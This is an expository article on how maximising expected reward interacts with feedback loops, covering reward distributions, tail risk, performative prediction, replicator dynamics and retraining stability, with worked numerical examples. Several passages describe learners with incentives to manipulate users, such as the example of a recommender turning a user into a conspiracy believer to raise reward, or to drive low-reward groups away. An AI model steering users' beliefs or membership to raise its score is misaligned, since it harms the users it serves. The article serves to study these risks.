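# How optimising expected reward can sustain feedback loops that reshape reward distributions

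## Expected reward, reward distributions and feedback loops

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. The usual aim is to maximise the average score. Many such systems interact with people, and one that recommends videos or answers questions can change the people who supply its next scores. These changes may raise the average even as some users fare worse, risks grow, or the system's output becomes less varied. Explaining how this happens, and how far maximising the average contributes to it, draws on statistics and control theory as much as on machine learning.

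### Reward and its average

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next, and a reward is the number the system receives after acting. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with an imaginary video app. The action is the choice of the next video, the observations are the videos the user has watched or skipped, and an obvious reward is watch time. The algorithm learns the policy by recommending videos, measuring how long the user watches, and adjusting its recommendations.

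Since an action may pay off only later, the learner adds up rewards over time. The return is that sum, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works out, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 when γ is 0.99. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is myopic. Chance enters through the world and often through the policy too, so the same policy can produce many different returns. The standard objective is therefore an expected value: the average over everything that can happen, weighted by probability. For a single reward this is the expected reward, or mean reward. (In tasks that never end, textbooks replace the sum of rewards with a long-run average per step and call that the "average reward", a narrower use of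 the phrase than the everyday one.)

A reward distribution lists every possible reward with its probability, so it contains much more information than its mean. For example, three hypothetical policies could each give rewards between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Possible rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Average of the worst tenth | Chance of more than 0.9 | Expected best of ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
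| Steady | 0.50 always | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Jackpot | 0.45 (90%) or 0.95 (10%) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 10% | 0.78 |
| Mishap | 0.55 (90%) or 0.05 (10%) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0% | 0.55 |

A learner that maximises expected reward has no reason to choose among them. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, distinguishes Steady from the other two but not Jackpot from Mishap, which are mirror images. Jackpot and Mishap do differ in the average over the worst tenth of outcomes, which is an instance of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. They also differ in the probability that the reward exceeds 0.9. The probability of exceeding a given threshold is called a tail probability. Somebody who can draw ten answers from a model and keep the best would want Jackpot, while a patient who gets one treatment would have good reason to avoid Mishap.

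An identity ties the mean to the tails. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, write p(τ) for the probability that a reward between 0 and 1 exceeds the threshold τ. The expected reward is then the area under the curve of p:

E[r] = ∫₀¹ p(τ) dτ

The mean reward equals the area under the curve because each reward equals the length of the range of thresholds it exceeds. For example, a reward of 0.45 exceeds only the thresholds between 0 and 0.45. Averaging these lengths over all rewards therefore gives both the mean and the area. For Jackpot, the curve is at 1 up to 0.45 and at 0.1 from there to 0.95, so the area is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. For Mishap, it is at 1 up to 0.05 and at 0.9 from there to 0.55, so the area is 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50.

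The objective depends only on the area. If a change in behaviour removes a strip of area at the low thresholds and adds an equal strip at the high ones, expected reward does not change. Ramasubramanian and colleagues focus on the upper end, because a policy that has lost its rare excellent answers gains little from extra tries. The identity also holds at the lower end, where losing area means less protection against bad results.

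### A distribution over what?

"Ten per cent of rewards are 0.05" can describe very different situations. One user in ten may get the bad result every time, or every user may get it one day in ten. One training run in ten may produce a system that fails everybody, or one in ten of a model's answers to the same question may be poor. The table's row for Mishap fits all four cases, but they need very different remedies. For example, serving a neglected group better would not prevent unlucky training runs.

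*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separately measures variation over time within a training run, across training runs, and across repeated trials of a finished policy. For each, it records the width of the distribution and its lower tail. On simulated control tasks and on 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

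Rewards are non-ergodic when their average over many parallel runs differs from their average over time in one long run. The two averages can even favour different policies. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where somebody has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot for good on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. Across many robots that each make one trip, the direct route earns an average of about 89 points and the safe one 80. But only about 37 per cent of robots would survive a hundred trips through the crowd, and practically none would survive in the long run.

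Part of the trouble in this example is the short horizon. If the designer counts the total reward over a fixed number of trips, the safe route has the higher expected total when that number is 23 or more. The example therefore shows the risk of averaging over single trips, but it is only weak evidence against using expected values in general. Baumann and colleagues also give a harder case, a betting game in which a longer horizon does not help.

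### Feedback loops

None of this requires the reward distribution to change. A change requires the system's output to return to it as input. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) uses the definition from dynamical systems theory, in which a system is closed-loop if its output returns to any of its components and open-loop otherwise. A feedback loop in a learning system is then a cycle in which the system's behaviour changes its surroundings, and those changes alter later rewards or training data.

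A self-reinforcing loop amplifies a deviation. For example, a lender may charge a higher interest rate to a borrower it judges risky, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the lender records this as confirmation of its judgement. A self-correcting loop counteracts the deviation. If inspectors make extra visits to places where incidents are frequent, incidents there fall and there is less reason for the extra visits. Engineers call the first kind positive feedback and the second negative feedback, which can mislead because positive feedback is often the harmful kind.

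Whether a loop corrects deviations or reinforces them does not determine where it ends up. A correction can overshoot. If each round pushes back by 220 per cent of the deviation, a deviation of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and the swings keep growing. Reinforcement can reach a limit and stop. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender whose suggestions move users' interest in an item up or down on a scale from 0 to 1. Interested users tended to see the item and grew more interested, while the others lost interest, and the population settled into two camps, a stable but hardly desirable state. Feedback loops are not always harmful, however. In another of their simulations, the recommender initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, and the clicks produced by its own recommendations gradually removed the error.

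Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three levels of feedback loop by how far their effects reach, which a thermostat can illustrate. In control feedback, the system's actions respond to its surroundings while its rule stays the same, as when an ordinary thermostat measures the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. In behavioural feedback, the system also revises its rule. A smart thermostat does this when it evaluates how steady the room has been and, for instance, starts the furnace sooner. In exogenous feedback, the domain itself shifts in response to the system, in ways the designers didn't specify. Once many homes have smart thermostats, for example, people's idea of a comfortable home may change, and so may the electrical load of a whole town.

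Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same scheme to chatbots. The model's reply to the conversation so far is control feedback, further training on users' ratings is behavioural feedback, and the effects of chatbots on web search and professional writing are exogenous feedback. A learner with rich enough observations and a long enough planning horizon could in principle optimise over exogenous feedback too, but Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this is possible in practice. If they are right, a deployed system is not optimised to cause or prevent some of its largest effects.

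### Shift that the learner causes

Such loops cause what *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. A crash-prediction system that learned from summer data faces distributional shift when it meets snowy roads, but the shift is not auto-induced because the system did not cause the snow. A news recommender does change its own inputs if it drives moderate readers away, which alters the mix of people it serves, or if it shifts the tastes of those who stay, which alters how a given person responds.

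Such a shift can be harmless or even intended. A working collision warning makes drivers brake, which prevents the crash it predicted. Krueger and colleagues call this a self-refuting prediction and count it as desirable, because the change in the data serves the goal of fewer crashes. Retraining still needs care, because a developer who logged every avoided crash as a false alarm would train the next version not to warn drivers. Krueger and colleagues worry mainly about learners that come to exploit the shift for a better score.

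*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) calls distribution shift endogenous when the deployed model causes it and exogenous when it would have happened anyway. Gilbert and colleagues use "exogenous" differently, for feedback that starts with the system and returns to it through society, so much of what they call exogenous is endogenous in Lee and Zrnic's terms. Lee and Zrnic add that real shift is rarely purely one or the other, which makes feedback loops hard to diagnose. Diagnosis is harder still because, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, the effects of these loops may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

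### Four routes into the distribution

Splitting the reward distribution into parts helps show where a feedback loop can take hold. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) writes a population of users as a mixture, P = Σₖ αₖPₖ, where αₖ is the share of group k and Pₖ is the distribution within that group. A reward distribution can be split the same way, and the groups can also be kinds of situation. If μₖ is the mean reward in group k, the overall mean is Σₖ αₖμₖ.

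Within a situation, one can go a step further. Let π(o|k) be the probability that the learner produces outcome o in situation k, let vₖ(o) be the score of that outcome per unit staked, and let sₖ be the size of the stake. Then

E[r] = Σₖ αₖ Σₒ π(o|k) · sₖ · vₖ(o)

Each of the four factors can depend on what the system did earlier, and each therefore gives a loop a way in. (How a learner's updates respond to that dependence is a separate matter, which turns on the two parts of the gradient of expected reward: doing better on the present distribution, and changing it.)

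The shares αₖ depend on which users are present. Suppose 900 users of a speech recogniser get a reward of 0.8 and 100 users with a less common accent get 0.3. The mean is 0.75. If 80 of the 100 leave, the mean among the remaining users rises to about 0.79, although the recogniser has not improved for anyone. Hashimoto and colleagues study this pattern with losses instead of rewards. A low average loss can hide a high loss in a small group, and when that group leaves, the next round of training lacks its data.

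Loops can also change how much is at stake, the factor sₖ. In the betting game of Baumann and colleagues, a player who invests everything gains 50 per cent on heads and loses 40 per cent on tails, and the result becomes the next stake. After two tosses, a stake of 100 becomes 225, 90, 90 or 36. The coin and the odds stay the same, and the spread comes entirely from each result setting the scale of the next.

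What is rewarded, vₖ(o), may also change, because the system can change the minds of the people who do the scoring. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the user and the action stay the same but the user's standard of judgement changes. The user, Bob, does not want to see conspiracy theories, so showing them to him scores −100 at first. Once he has become a believer, the same action scores +100. Three such steps in a row therefore add up to +100, with −100 for the first and +100 for each of the next two.

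The remaining factor, π(o|k), describes which outcomes the learner samples, and a loop can run through it even if the outside world doesn't change. A learner that trains on its own attempts learns most about what it already does often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the objective, in which the policy's own probability multiplies each outcome's reward. Suppose two outcomes both earn 1, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and everything else earns 0. The mean is 0.5, so each good outcome beats it by 0.5. In their idealised model, each outcome gets a push equal to its probability times that margin, which is 0.15 for the more common outcome and 0.10 for the rarer one. The gap between their probabilities therefore widens, even though both earn the same reward.

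These routes only partly match other classifications. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five types of loop by which component of the decision process the system's decision affects. Their sampling loop is the route through who is present, and their individual loop, in which a recommendation changes a person's opinions, is close to the route through what is rewarded. But they also include a loop that changes only a person's measured features, such as a credit score, and not their actual ability to repay. This loop changes the learner's information about a case and affects rewards only through later decisions. Several loops can also run at once. For example, a lending system may change who applies, their credit scores and how many of them repay.

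## How an average-reward objective acts on a distribution it can change

A learner can have ways to change its reward distribution without using them. Whether and how an average-reward learner uses them depends on the gradient of its objective, which measures how expected reward responds to small changes in the learner's parameters.

### Two terms in one gradient

Let θ be the learner's parameters and z a piece of data, such as one user's visit or one day's sales. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the world's response with a distribution map, a rule D(θ) that gives the distribution of data that results when somebody deploys a system with parameters θ. If p_θ(z) is the density of that distribution, the expected reward is

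J(θ) = E[r(z;θ)] = ∫ r(z;θ) p_θ(z) dz

The parameters appear twice, once in the reward, because the system acts differently, and once in the density, because the world responds. The product rule therefore gives two terms. Since ∇p_θ = p_θ ∇log p_θ, both are averages over the present data:

∇J(θ) = E[∇r(z;θ)] + E[r(z;θ) ∇log p_θ(z)]

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) make this split for losses in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, and only the sign differs for rewards. The direct term is the gain from doing better on the present distribution, and the shift term is the gain from changing that distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these two mechanisms learning and steering, respectively.

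The factor ∇log p_θ(z), called the score, is the relative rate at which data of kind z become more common as θ changes. It averages to zero because total probability is always one. Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* that one can therefore subtract the mean reward from r without changing the result. The shift term is thus a covariance between reward and score, and it pushes θ in directions that make data with above-average reward more common.

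Hamaguchi and colleagues use the example of a seller who sets profit margins to show why ignoring the shift is harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that average daily sales are 100 − 10θ when the margin is θ, so expected profit is θ(100 − 10θ). A higher margin earns more on each item sold, which gives the direct term 100 − 10θ, but it also drives customers away, which gives the shift term −10θ. The two terms cancel at θ = 5, where profit peaks at 250 a day. A seller who follows only the direct term keeps raising the margin as long as anything sells, and ends near θ = 10 with no sales and no profit.

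The same split works for large changes. Raising the margin from 4 to 6 would increase the seller's profit from 240 to 360 if sales stayed at yesterday's 60. But sales fall to 40, so profit returns to 240. Learning therefore contributes +120 and steering −120.

### Which learners include the shift term

A learner accounts for the shift if its updates include an estimate of the shift term. Reinforcement learning does this within an episode, the period over which it adds up rewards. If z is the user's state and r(z;θ) is the average immediate reward of the learner's choices in that state, the direct term covers better choices in the states the learner already meets, and the shift term covers choices that lead to better states later. A standard policy-gradient method estimates both together. It multiplies the gradient of an action's log-probability by the return that followed, so a recommendation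 gets credit for clicks it brings about next week if next week belongs to the same episode. The method needs no model of the user, because the user's response to a given action doesn't depend on θ. A myopic learner's updates omit the shift term because they count only immediate reward.

This works only if the world responds to actions, but sometimes it responds to the policy as a whole. Izzo and colleagues mention a bank that judges default risk partly by how many credit lines a customer has open, which may lead customers to open more. These customers are reacting to the rule, perhaps before the bank has made any decision about them. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced a framework for such cases, in which both the transitions between states and the rewards depend on the deployed policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative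 Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) points out that conventional reinforcement learning is the special case in which neither depends on the policy. The conventional gradient lacks the terms for a population that adapts to the rule.

Periodic retraining misses more. In the procedure that Perdomo and colleagues analyse, the developer deploys a model, collects data, and finds the best parameters for those data:

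θₜ₊₁ = argmax over θ of E[r(z;θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

During the maximisation, the distribution stays as the last model left it, so only the direct term matters. Such retraining may settle on a performatively stable system, which is optimal for the data it produces but may not be the performatively optimal system, the one with the highest J. Reinforcement learning also treats the distribution as fixed between versions when developers retrain in rounds. Chen and Huang describe earlier methods that solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in each round, with the environment fixed as the previous policy left it. Training can therefore account for the shift a recommender causes within a session but not the shift from one month's version to the next.

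A developer can estimate the missing term, but doing so takes many deployments. At every step, the main algorithm of Hamaguchi and colleagues deploys two slightly altered versions of the system for each parameter and compares the resulting data. A seller with ten prices would need 20 extra deployments per step. The method is impractical for a neural network with a billion parameters, though less demanding approximations exist.

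### What happens to the spread

Even a learner with the complete gradient follows the mean and nothing else. If the reward depends on θ only through the data, the same calculation gives the gradients of other features of the reward distribution:

∇Var(r) = Cov((r − J)², ∇log p_θ)

∇P(r > τ) = Cov(1[r > τ], ∇log p_θ)

Here 1[r > τ] is 1 when the reward exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Variance and tail probability each have their own covariance with the score, but the update uses neither covariance, so variance and tail probability can each rise or fall while the mean rises.

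Suppose a feedback loop slowly replaces the policy that always earns 0.50 with one that earns 0.57 nine times in ten and 0.05 otherwise. The mean rises to 0.518, so a learner that detects the change reinforces it, even though the average over the worst tenth of outcomes falls from 0.50 to 0.05. The seller is a milder case. If daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent purchases, raising the margin from 2 to 5 increases average daily profit from 160 to 250 and its standard deviation from about 18 to 35.

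An average-reward objective doesn't account for who gains and who loses, even when the distribution is fixed. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools, and count an update as reliable if it raises expected reward over a fixed distribution of user tasks. Gains on tasks that used to fail can therefore offset losses on tasks that used to succeed. With a failure rate of 20 per cent, for example, their condition lets the average reward on previously successful tasks fall by 0.05, provided the previously failed tasks add more than 0.04 to the overall mean. One in twenty previously solved tasks could then fail outright. Cai and colleagues note that a rise in overall expected reward does not describe what happens on individual tasks, and they derive a separate bound on those changes.

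If the good reward is 0.55, the result is the Mishap policy from the earlier table, whose mean is unchanged at 0.50. The objective therefore pushes the learner neither toward the change nor away from it, and the outcome depends on other influences, such as sampling noise, the starting point, a regularising penalty or a product manager's decision. Exact ties are rare, but in a near-tie the objective's pull is so weak that these influences can easily outweigh it.

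If the good reward is only 0.53, the mean falls to 0.482. A learner with the shift term now resists the change, but in proportion to the 0.018 drop in the mean, not the 0.45 drop in the worst tenth. A learner without the term cannot resist, and its direct term may push it to lower the mean further, as happened to the seller. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs an extreme case in which retraining without regard to the shift leads to the parameters with the highest true loss.

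### When shares follow rewards

The simplest loop to work out in full runs through the shares αₖ of different groups of users. Let group k have a fixed mean reward rₖ, write r̄ for the overall mean Σₖ αₖrₖ, and suppose that each share changes in proportion to its group's margin over that mean:

αₖ′ = αₖ(rₖ − r̄)

Biologists know this as the replicator equation. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, derives it for types of organism whose numbers each grow at a rate equal to the type's fitness. With users in place of organisms and reward in place of fitness, the mean changes at the rate

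r̄′ = Σₖ αₖ′rₖ = Σₖ αₖ(rₖ − r̄)rₖ = Σₖ αₖ(rₖ − r̄)²

The last step works because the margins average to zero, so subtracting r̄ from the final rₖ makes no difference. What remains is the variance between groups. The mean therefore rises for as long as the groups differ, and fastest when they differ most. Differentiating the variance V in the same way gives

V′ = Σₖ αₖ(rₖ − r̄)³

which is the third central moment, a measure of lopsidedness. It is positive when the distribution has its longer tail above the mean and negative when the longer tail lies below. Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, give the general pattern: each cumulant of the distribution changes at a rate equal to the next one. (Cumulants are a series of summary statistics, of which the first three are the mean, the variance and the third central moment.)

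If two groups start at equal size with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, the mean reward is initially 0.7 and the variance is 0.04. The high-reward group's share then follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−0.4t)), which determines the mean and variance at each later time.

| Time | Share of low group | Mean | Variance | Third central moment | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.700 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.50 |
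| 2 | 31% | 0.776 | 0.0342 | −0.0052 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.852 | 0.0168 | −0.0051 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 0.893 | 0.0028 | −0.0011 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.2% | 0.899 | 0.0004 | −0.0002 | 0.89 |

Neither group's reward has changed, yet the mean has risen from 0.70 to almost 0.90. The variance has fallen almost to zero, and even the measured reward of the worst tenth rises once the low group makes up less than a tenth of the population. Anyone who monitored these statistics over current users would see steady progress. They also couldn't tell from the groups' shares whether the low group had shrunk. It may still be growing, but more slowly than the high group. If the high group stays the same size, the low group has shrunk by time 10 to under 2 per cent of its original size.

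The variance doesn't always fall. If the high group starts with 10 per cent of users, the third central moment is positive and the variance rises from 0.0144 to 0.04 at about time 5.5, when the groups are equal in size, and then declines. Ahmed and colleagues make the same point about natural selection, which biologists tend to think of as reducing variety.

Real systems often change in rounds instead of continuously. If each round multiplies each group's size by its reward, Ahmed and colleagues' discrete version applies, and the mean reward rises by the variance divided by the mean. In the example, the first round raises it by 0.04/0.7, or about 0.057.

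### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

The result for the mean is a version of what the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1930 called the fundamental theorem of natural selection: the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Read as a claim about the whole change in mean fitness, Baez explains, this holds only under very restrictive conditions, because fitnesses can change too. The product rule then adds a second term:

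r̄′ = Var(r) + Σₖ αₖrₖ′

Fisher's defenders take the theorem to be about the first term alone. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, reports that Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness. Researchers still dispute whether isolating selection in this way is enlightening or misleading, and Frank sees merit in both views. Frank also observes that gradient descent relies on the same method of varying one thing while holding the rest constant.

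For change in rounds, the corresponding statement is the Price equation. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

Δr̄ = Cov(wₖ, rₖ) + E[wₖΔrₖ]

where wₖ is the factor by which group k's share grows. The covariance is the effect of selection, and the other term collects changes within the groups. In the two-group example, selection adds 0.057 in the first round. Suppose the system meanwhile gets worse for everybody by 0.03. The mean still rises, by 0.027, although each group is worse off than before.

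The selection covariance and the shift term have the same form, pairing reward with the relative rate at which something becomes more common. In the replicator model, the mean rises because of the assumption that shares grow with reward. If they grow with something else, such as advertising spend, the covariance can be negative and the mean can fall. Gardner stresses that the Price equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. The prediction comes from the model's assumptions, which are strong: growth exactly proportional to the reward margin, populations large enough for chance not to matter, no newcomers from outside and no switching between groups. The model also leaves out variation within groups, which adds to the total spread.

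The assumption of fixed rewards matters most. For example, aggressive users on a forum might always earn 0.2 more than quiet ones, while everyone's reward falls by 0.5α, where α is the aggressive users' share. That share would keep growing. If a quiet user in an entirely quiet forum earns 0.5, the mean reward is 0.5 − 0.3α, so it falls towards 0.2 as aggressive users take over. Selection still raises the mean at a rate equal to the variance in reward, but the second term, the fall in everyone's reward, lowers it faster. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) describes other systems that never settle, in which the mix of types keeps cycling and mean fitness rises and falls around a constant average.

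### Loops that run without a push

Nobody in the forum is maximising expected reward, and the loop would run under any learner that left the users' behaviour alone, or with no learner at all. The objective can therefore be criticised only for failing to stop the loop, not for starting it, and whether it fails depends on the learner. A learner that accounted for α's effect on later rewards would have an incentive to restrain the aggressive users.

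*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses causal diagrams to distinguish the two kinds of loop. An agent's incentive to control a variable appears as a path from its action, through the variable, to its reward. If a recommender's choices affect users' sleep, but sleep does not affect any reward the recommender counts, there is no such path and no incentive, though the choices may still harm users' sleep. Krueger and colleagues note that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally, and that removing a learner's incentive to change people's preferences does not give it an incentive to preserve them.

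An experiment can test whether the objective pushes the distribution by comparing learners that differ only in the shift term. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) makes this comparison in a simulation where agents approve or reject applicants. The two learners share a policy network, optimiser and discount factor, but one treats the transitions as fixed while the other differentiates through the population's response. Any drift that appears equally under both can't come from the shift term.

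The direct term may still reinforce the feedback loop. For a population of groups, this term is Σₖ αₖ∇rₖ, so each group's influence on the next update is proportional to its current share. Suppose an adjustment would raise the high group's reward by 0.01 and lower the low group's by the same amount. At equal shares, it leaves the mean unchanged. Once the low group's share has fallen to 12 per cent, the same adjustment raises the mean by 0.0076, and a learner that doesn't model the loop will adopt it. That widens the gap between the groups and speeds up the next change in shares, so the objective helps sustain a loop it did not start.

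With the shift term included, the learner's incentive depends on which users the average counts. Suppose 100 users form the two equal groups from before, and the low group leaves for good. Reward per remaining user rises from 0.7 to 0.9, so a learner scored on that average has a reason to drive the low group out. A learner scored on total reward has a reason to keep the group, because the total falls from 70 to 45 when it leaves.

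## Whether repeated retraining settles, and on what distribution

When developers retrain a deployed system every month, each version changes the data used to train the next, and the versions may settle on a performatively stable system, cycle or diverge. Most of the theory concerns predictors that minimise an expected loss, which is expected reward with the sign reversed.

### When retraining converges

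In the analysis by Perdomo and colleagues, convergence depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters do:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness b limits how fast the loss gradient changes when a data point or a parameter moves. The curvature c is a lower bound on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum.

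Suppose two versions of a system differ by 1 in their parameters. Their data then differ by at most ε, so the gradients computed from the two data sets differ by at most εb. With curvature c, this moves the minimum by at most εb/c, so one round of retraining leaves the two versions at most ρ = εb/c apart. If ρ is below 1, there is a single stable point, and every round multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9 per cent of the initial distance.

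Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of these assumptions does not hold. In one of their examples, the system predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 if θ is lower. No stable point exists, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and each prediction is as wrong as it can be. Real populations can jump in a similar way. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff.

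The theorem also assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcome, but a lender sees repayments only from applicants it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on observed outcomes can undermine the guarantee of convergence.

### A loop that settles on a wider distribution

Even when retraining converges, it can make the system worse. Suppose a system predicts a single number θ under squared loss, (z − θ)², and the outcomes z across all cases follow a normal distribution with mean 1 + 0.5θ and standard deviation 1 + 0.5θ. A higher prediction thus raises the outcomes and also spreads them out. For a fixed distribution, the prediction with the lowest expected squared loss is the mean, so retraining follows the rule

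θₜ₊₁ = 1 + 0.5θₜ

Starting from θ = 0, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, tending to 2. Expected squared loss equals the variance plus the squared gap between the prediction and the mean, so the true expected loss of deploying θ is

(1 + 0.5θ)² + (1 − 0.5θ)² = 2 + 0.5θ²

| Deployed θ | Mean outcome | Standard deviation | Expected loss once deployed | Expected loss after refitting to the same data |
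|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.125 | 3.063 |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 3.531 | 3.516 |
| 2 (limit) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Each refit lowers the loss on the current data to its minimum. At the first refit, the developers would expect the loss to fall from 2 to 1, but after deployment it is 2.5. Refitting corrects the error in the mean but does not account for the increase in variance that deployment causes. By the end, the true loss and the standard deviation have both doubled. The performatively optimal system is the one the developers started with, θ = 0, whose loss is 2.

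Large errors become much more common with repeated retraining. The chance that a prediction misses by more than 4 rises from about 0.1 to 4.6 per cent, and the average loss in the worst tenth of cases rises from about 7.8 to 17.6.

The example meets every condition of the convergence theorem. Its sensitivity is about 0.58, and b and c are both 2, so ρ is also about 0.58. The direct term of the loss gradient is θ − 2, and the shift term is 2 for every θ. The two terms cancel at θ = 0, but retraining stops only where the direct term is zero, at θ = 2.

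Miller and colleagues give a similar example in which outcomes have a fixed mean μ and a standard deviation of εθ, so only the spread depends on θ. Retraining reaches μ in one round and stays there, however large ε is. The optimum is μ/(1 + ε²), and the loss at the stable point μ is 1 + ε² times the loss at the optimum, or ten times when ε is 3.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that under squared loss, a model flexible enough to fit each kind of case separately depends only on the average outcome for each kind. The update therefore doesn't depend on the variance of the outcomes, or on how common each kind of case is, as long as every kind still occurs.

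Whether θ = 0 is the better system depends on its purpose. It predicts 0 when outcomes average 1, and its loss is low because predicting a low value steers the outcomes closer together. A forecaster whose job is to predict the average accurately would have reason to prefer θ = 2.

### What stability leaves open

A performatively stable system may have a low mean reward, widely spread rewards and intolerable worst cases, because stability only requires it to outperform other systems on the data it produces itself.

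Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie within 2ℓε/c of each other, where ℓ is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This bound doesn't cover the normal example, because squared loss has no such limit when outcomes can lie arbitrarily far from the prediction. Where the bound does apply, it can be too loose to help. In Miller and colleagues' case, retraining leads to the highest true loss when ρ is between ½ and 1, a range in which retraining is certain to converge. With b = c = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ tends to 0, where the true loss, −0.25θ², is highest.

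The gap between stable and optimal models can matter even when feedback is weak. Miller and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust their recorded features to lower their predicted risk of default. At a sensitivity of only 0.0001, methods that seek the optimum classified applicants significantly more accurately than methods that seek stability. One optimum-seeking method first deploys random models to estimate the distribution map, then optimises against the estimate. It needed a few thousand samples, while a method that relied on trial and error alone had not fully converged after a million.

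In some loops, every model is stable. Miller and colleagues describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which the mean and standard deviation of outcomes both equal the prediction. Retraining returns whatever model the developer started with, so the final spread of outcomes depends entirely on that model.

A stable system can also turn equal cases into unequal ones. In Hardt's example, a video's average watch time is s + βf, where s is a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, f is the platform's prediction, and β measures how much a higher prediction raises watch time by making the video more prominent. For β between −1 and 1, retraining settles at s/(1 − β). If two videos both have an s of 1 minute but have β values of 0.5 and 0.8, their average watch times settle at 2 and 5 minutes. Both predictions are correct on average, but the difference between them comes entirely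 from the feedback loop.

### Strong feedback and mixtures of models

If β exceeds 1 in Hardt's model, retraining generally diverges. Hardt shows that a penalty of δf² on large predictions restores convergence if δ exceeds β − 1, because each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), which is then below 1. If β is the same for all videos, the resulting predictions are proportional to s and still rank the videos by quality.

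The penalty also changes where retraining settles. In the normal example, a penalty with δ = 1 moves the stable point from 2 to 0.67 and lowers the true loss from 4 to 2.2. The loss falls only because the penalty happens to pull θ towards the optimum. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

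Without a penalty, stable points may be hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. That problem probably has no efficient general algorithm. The result holds even for quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters.

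Hardt's basic model is also linear, yet a developer can calculate its stable point from three successive versions unless β is exactly 1. The two results are compatible because Hardt's predictions can take any value, which reduces stability to a set of linear equations. Anagnostides and colleagues confine the parameters to a bounded region, where the difficulty is working out which limits bind. Their theorem also concerns the worst case, so typical feedback loops may be easier.

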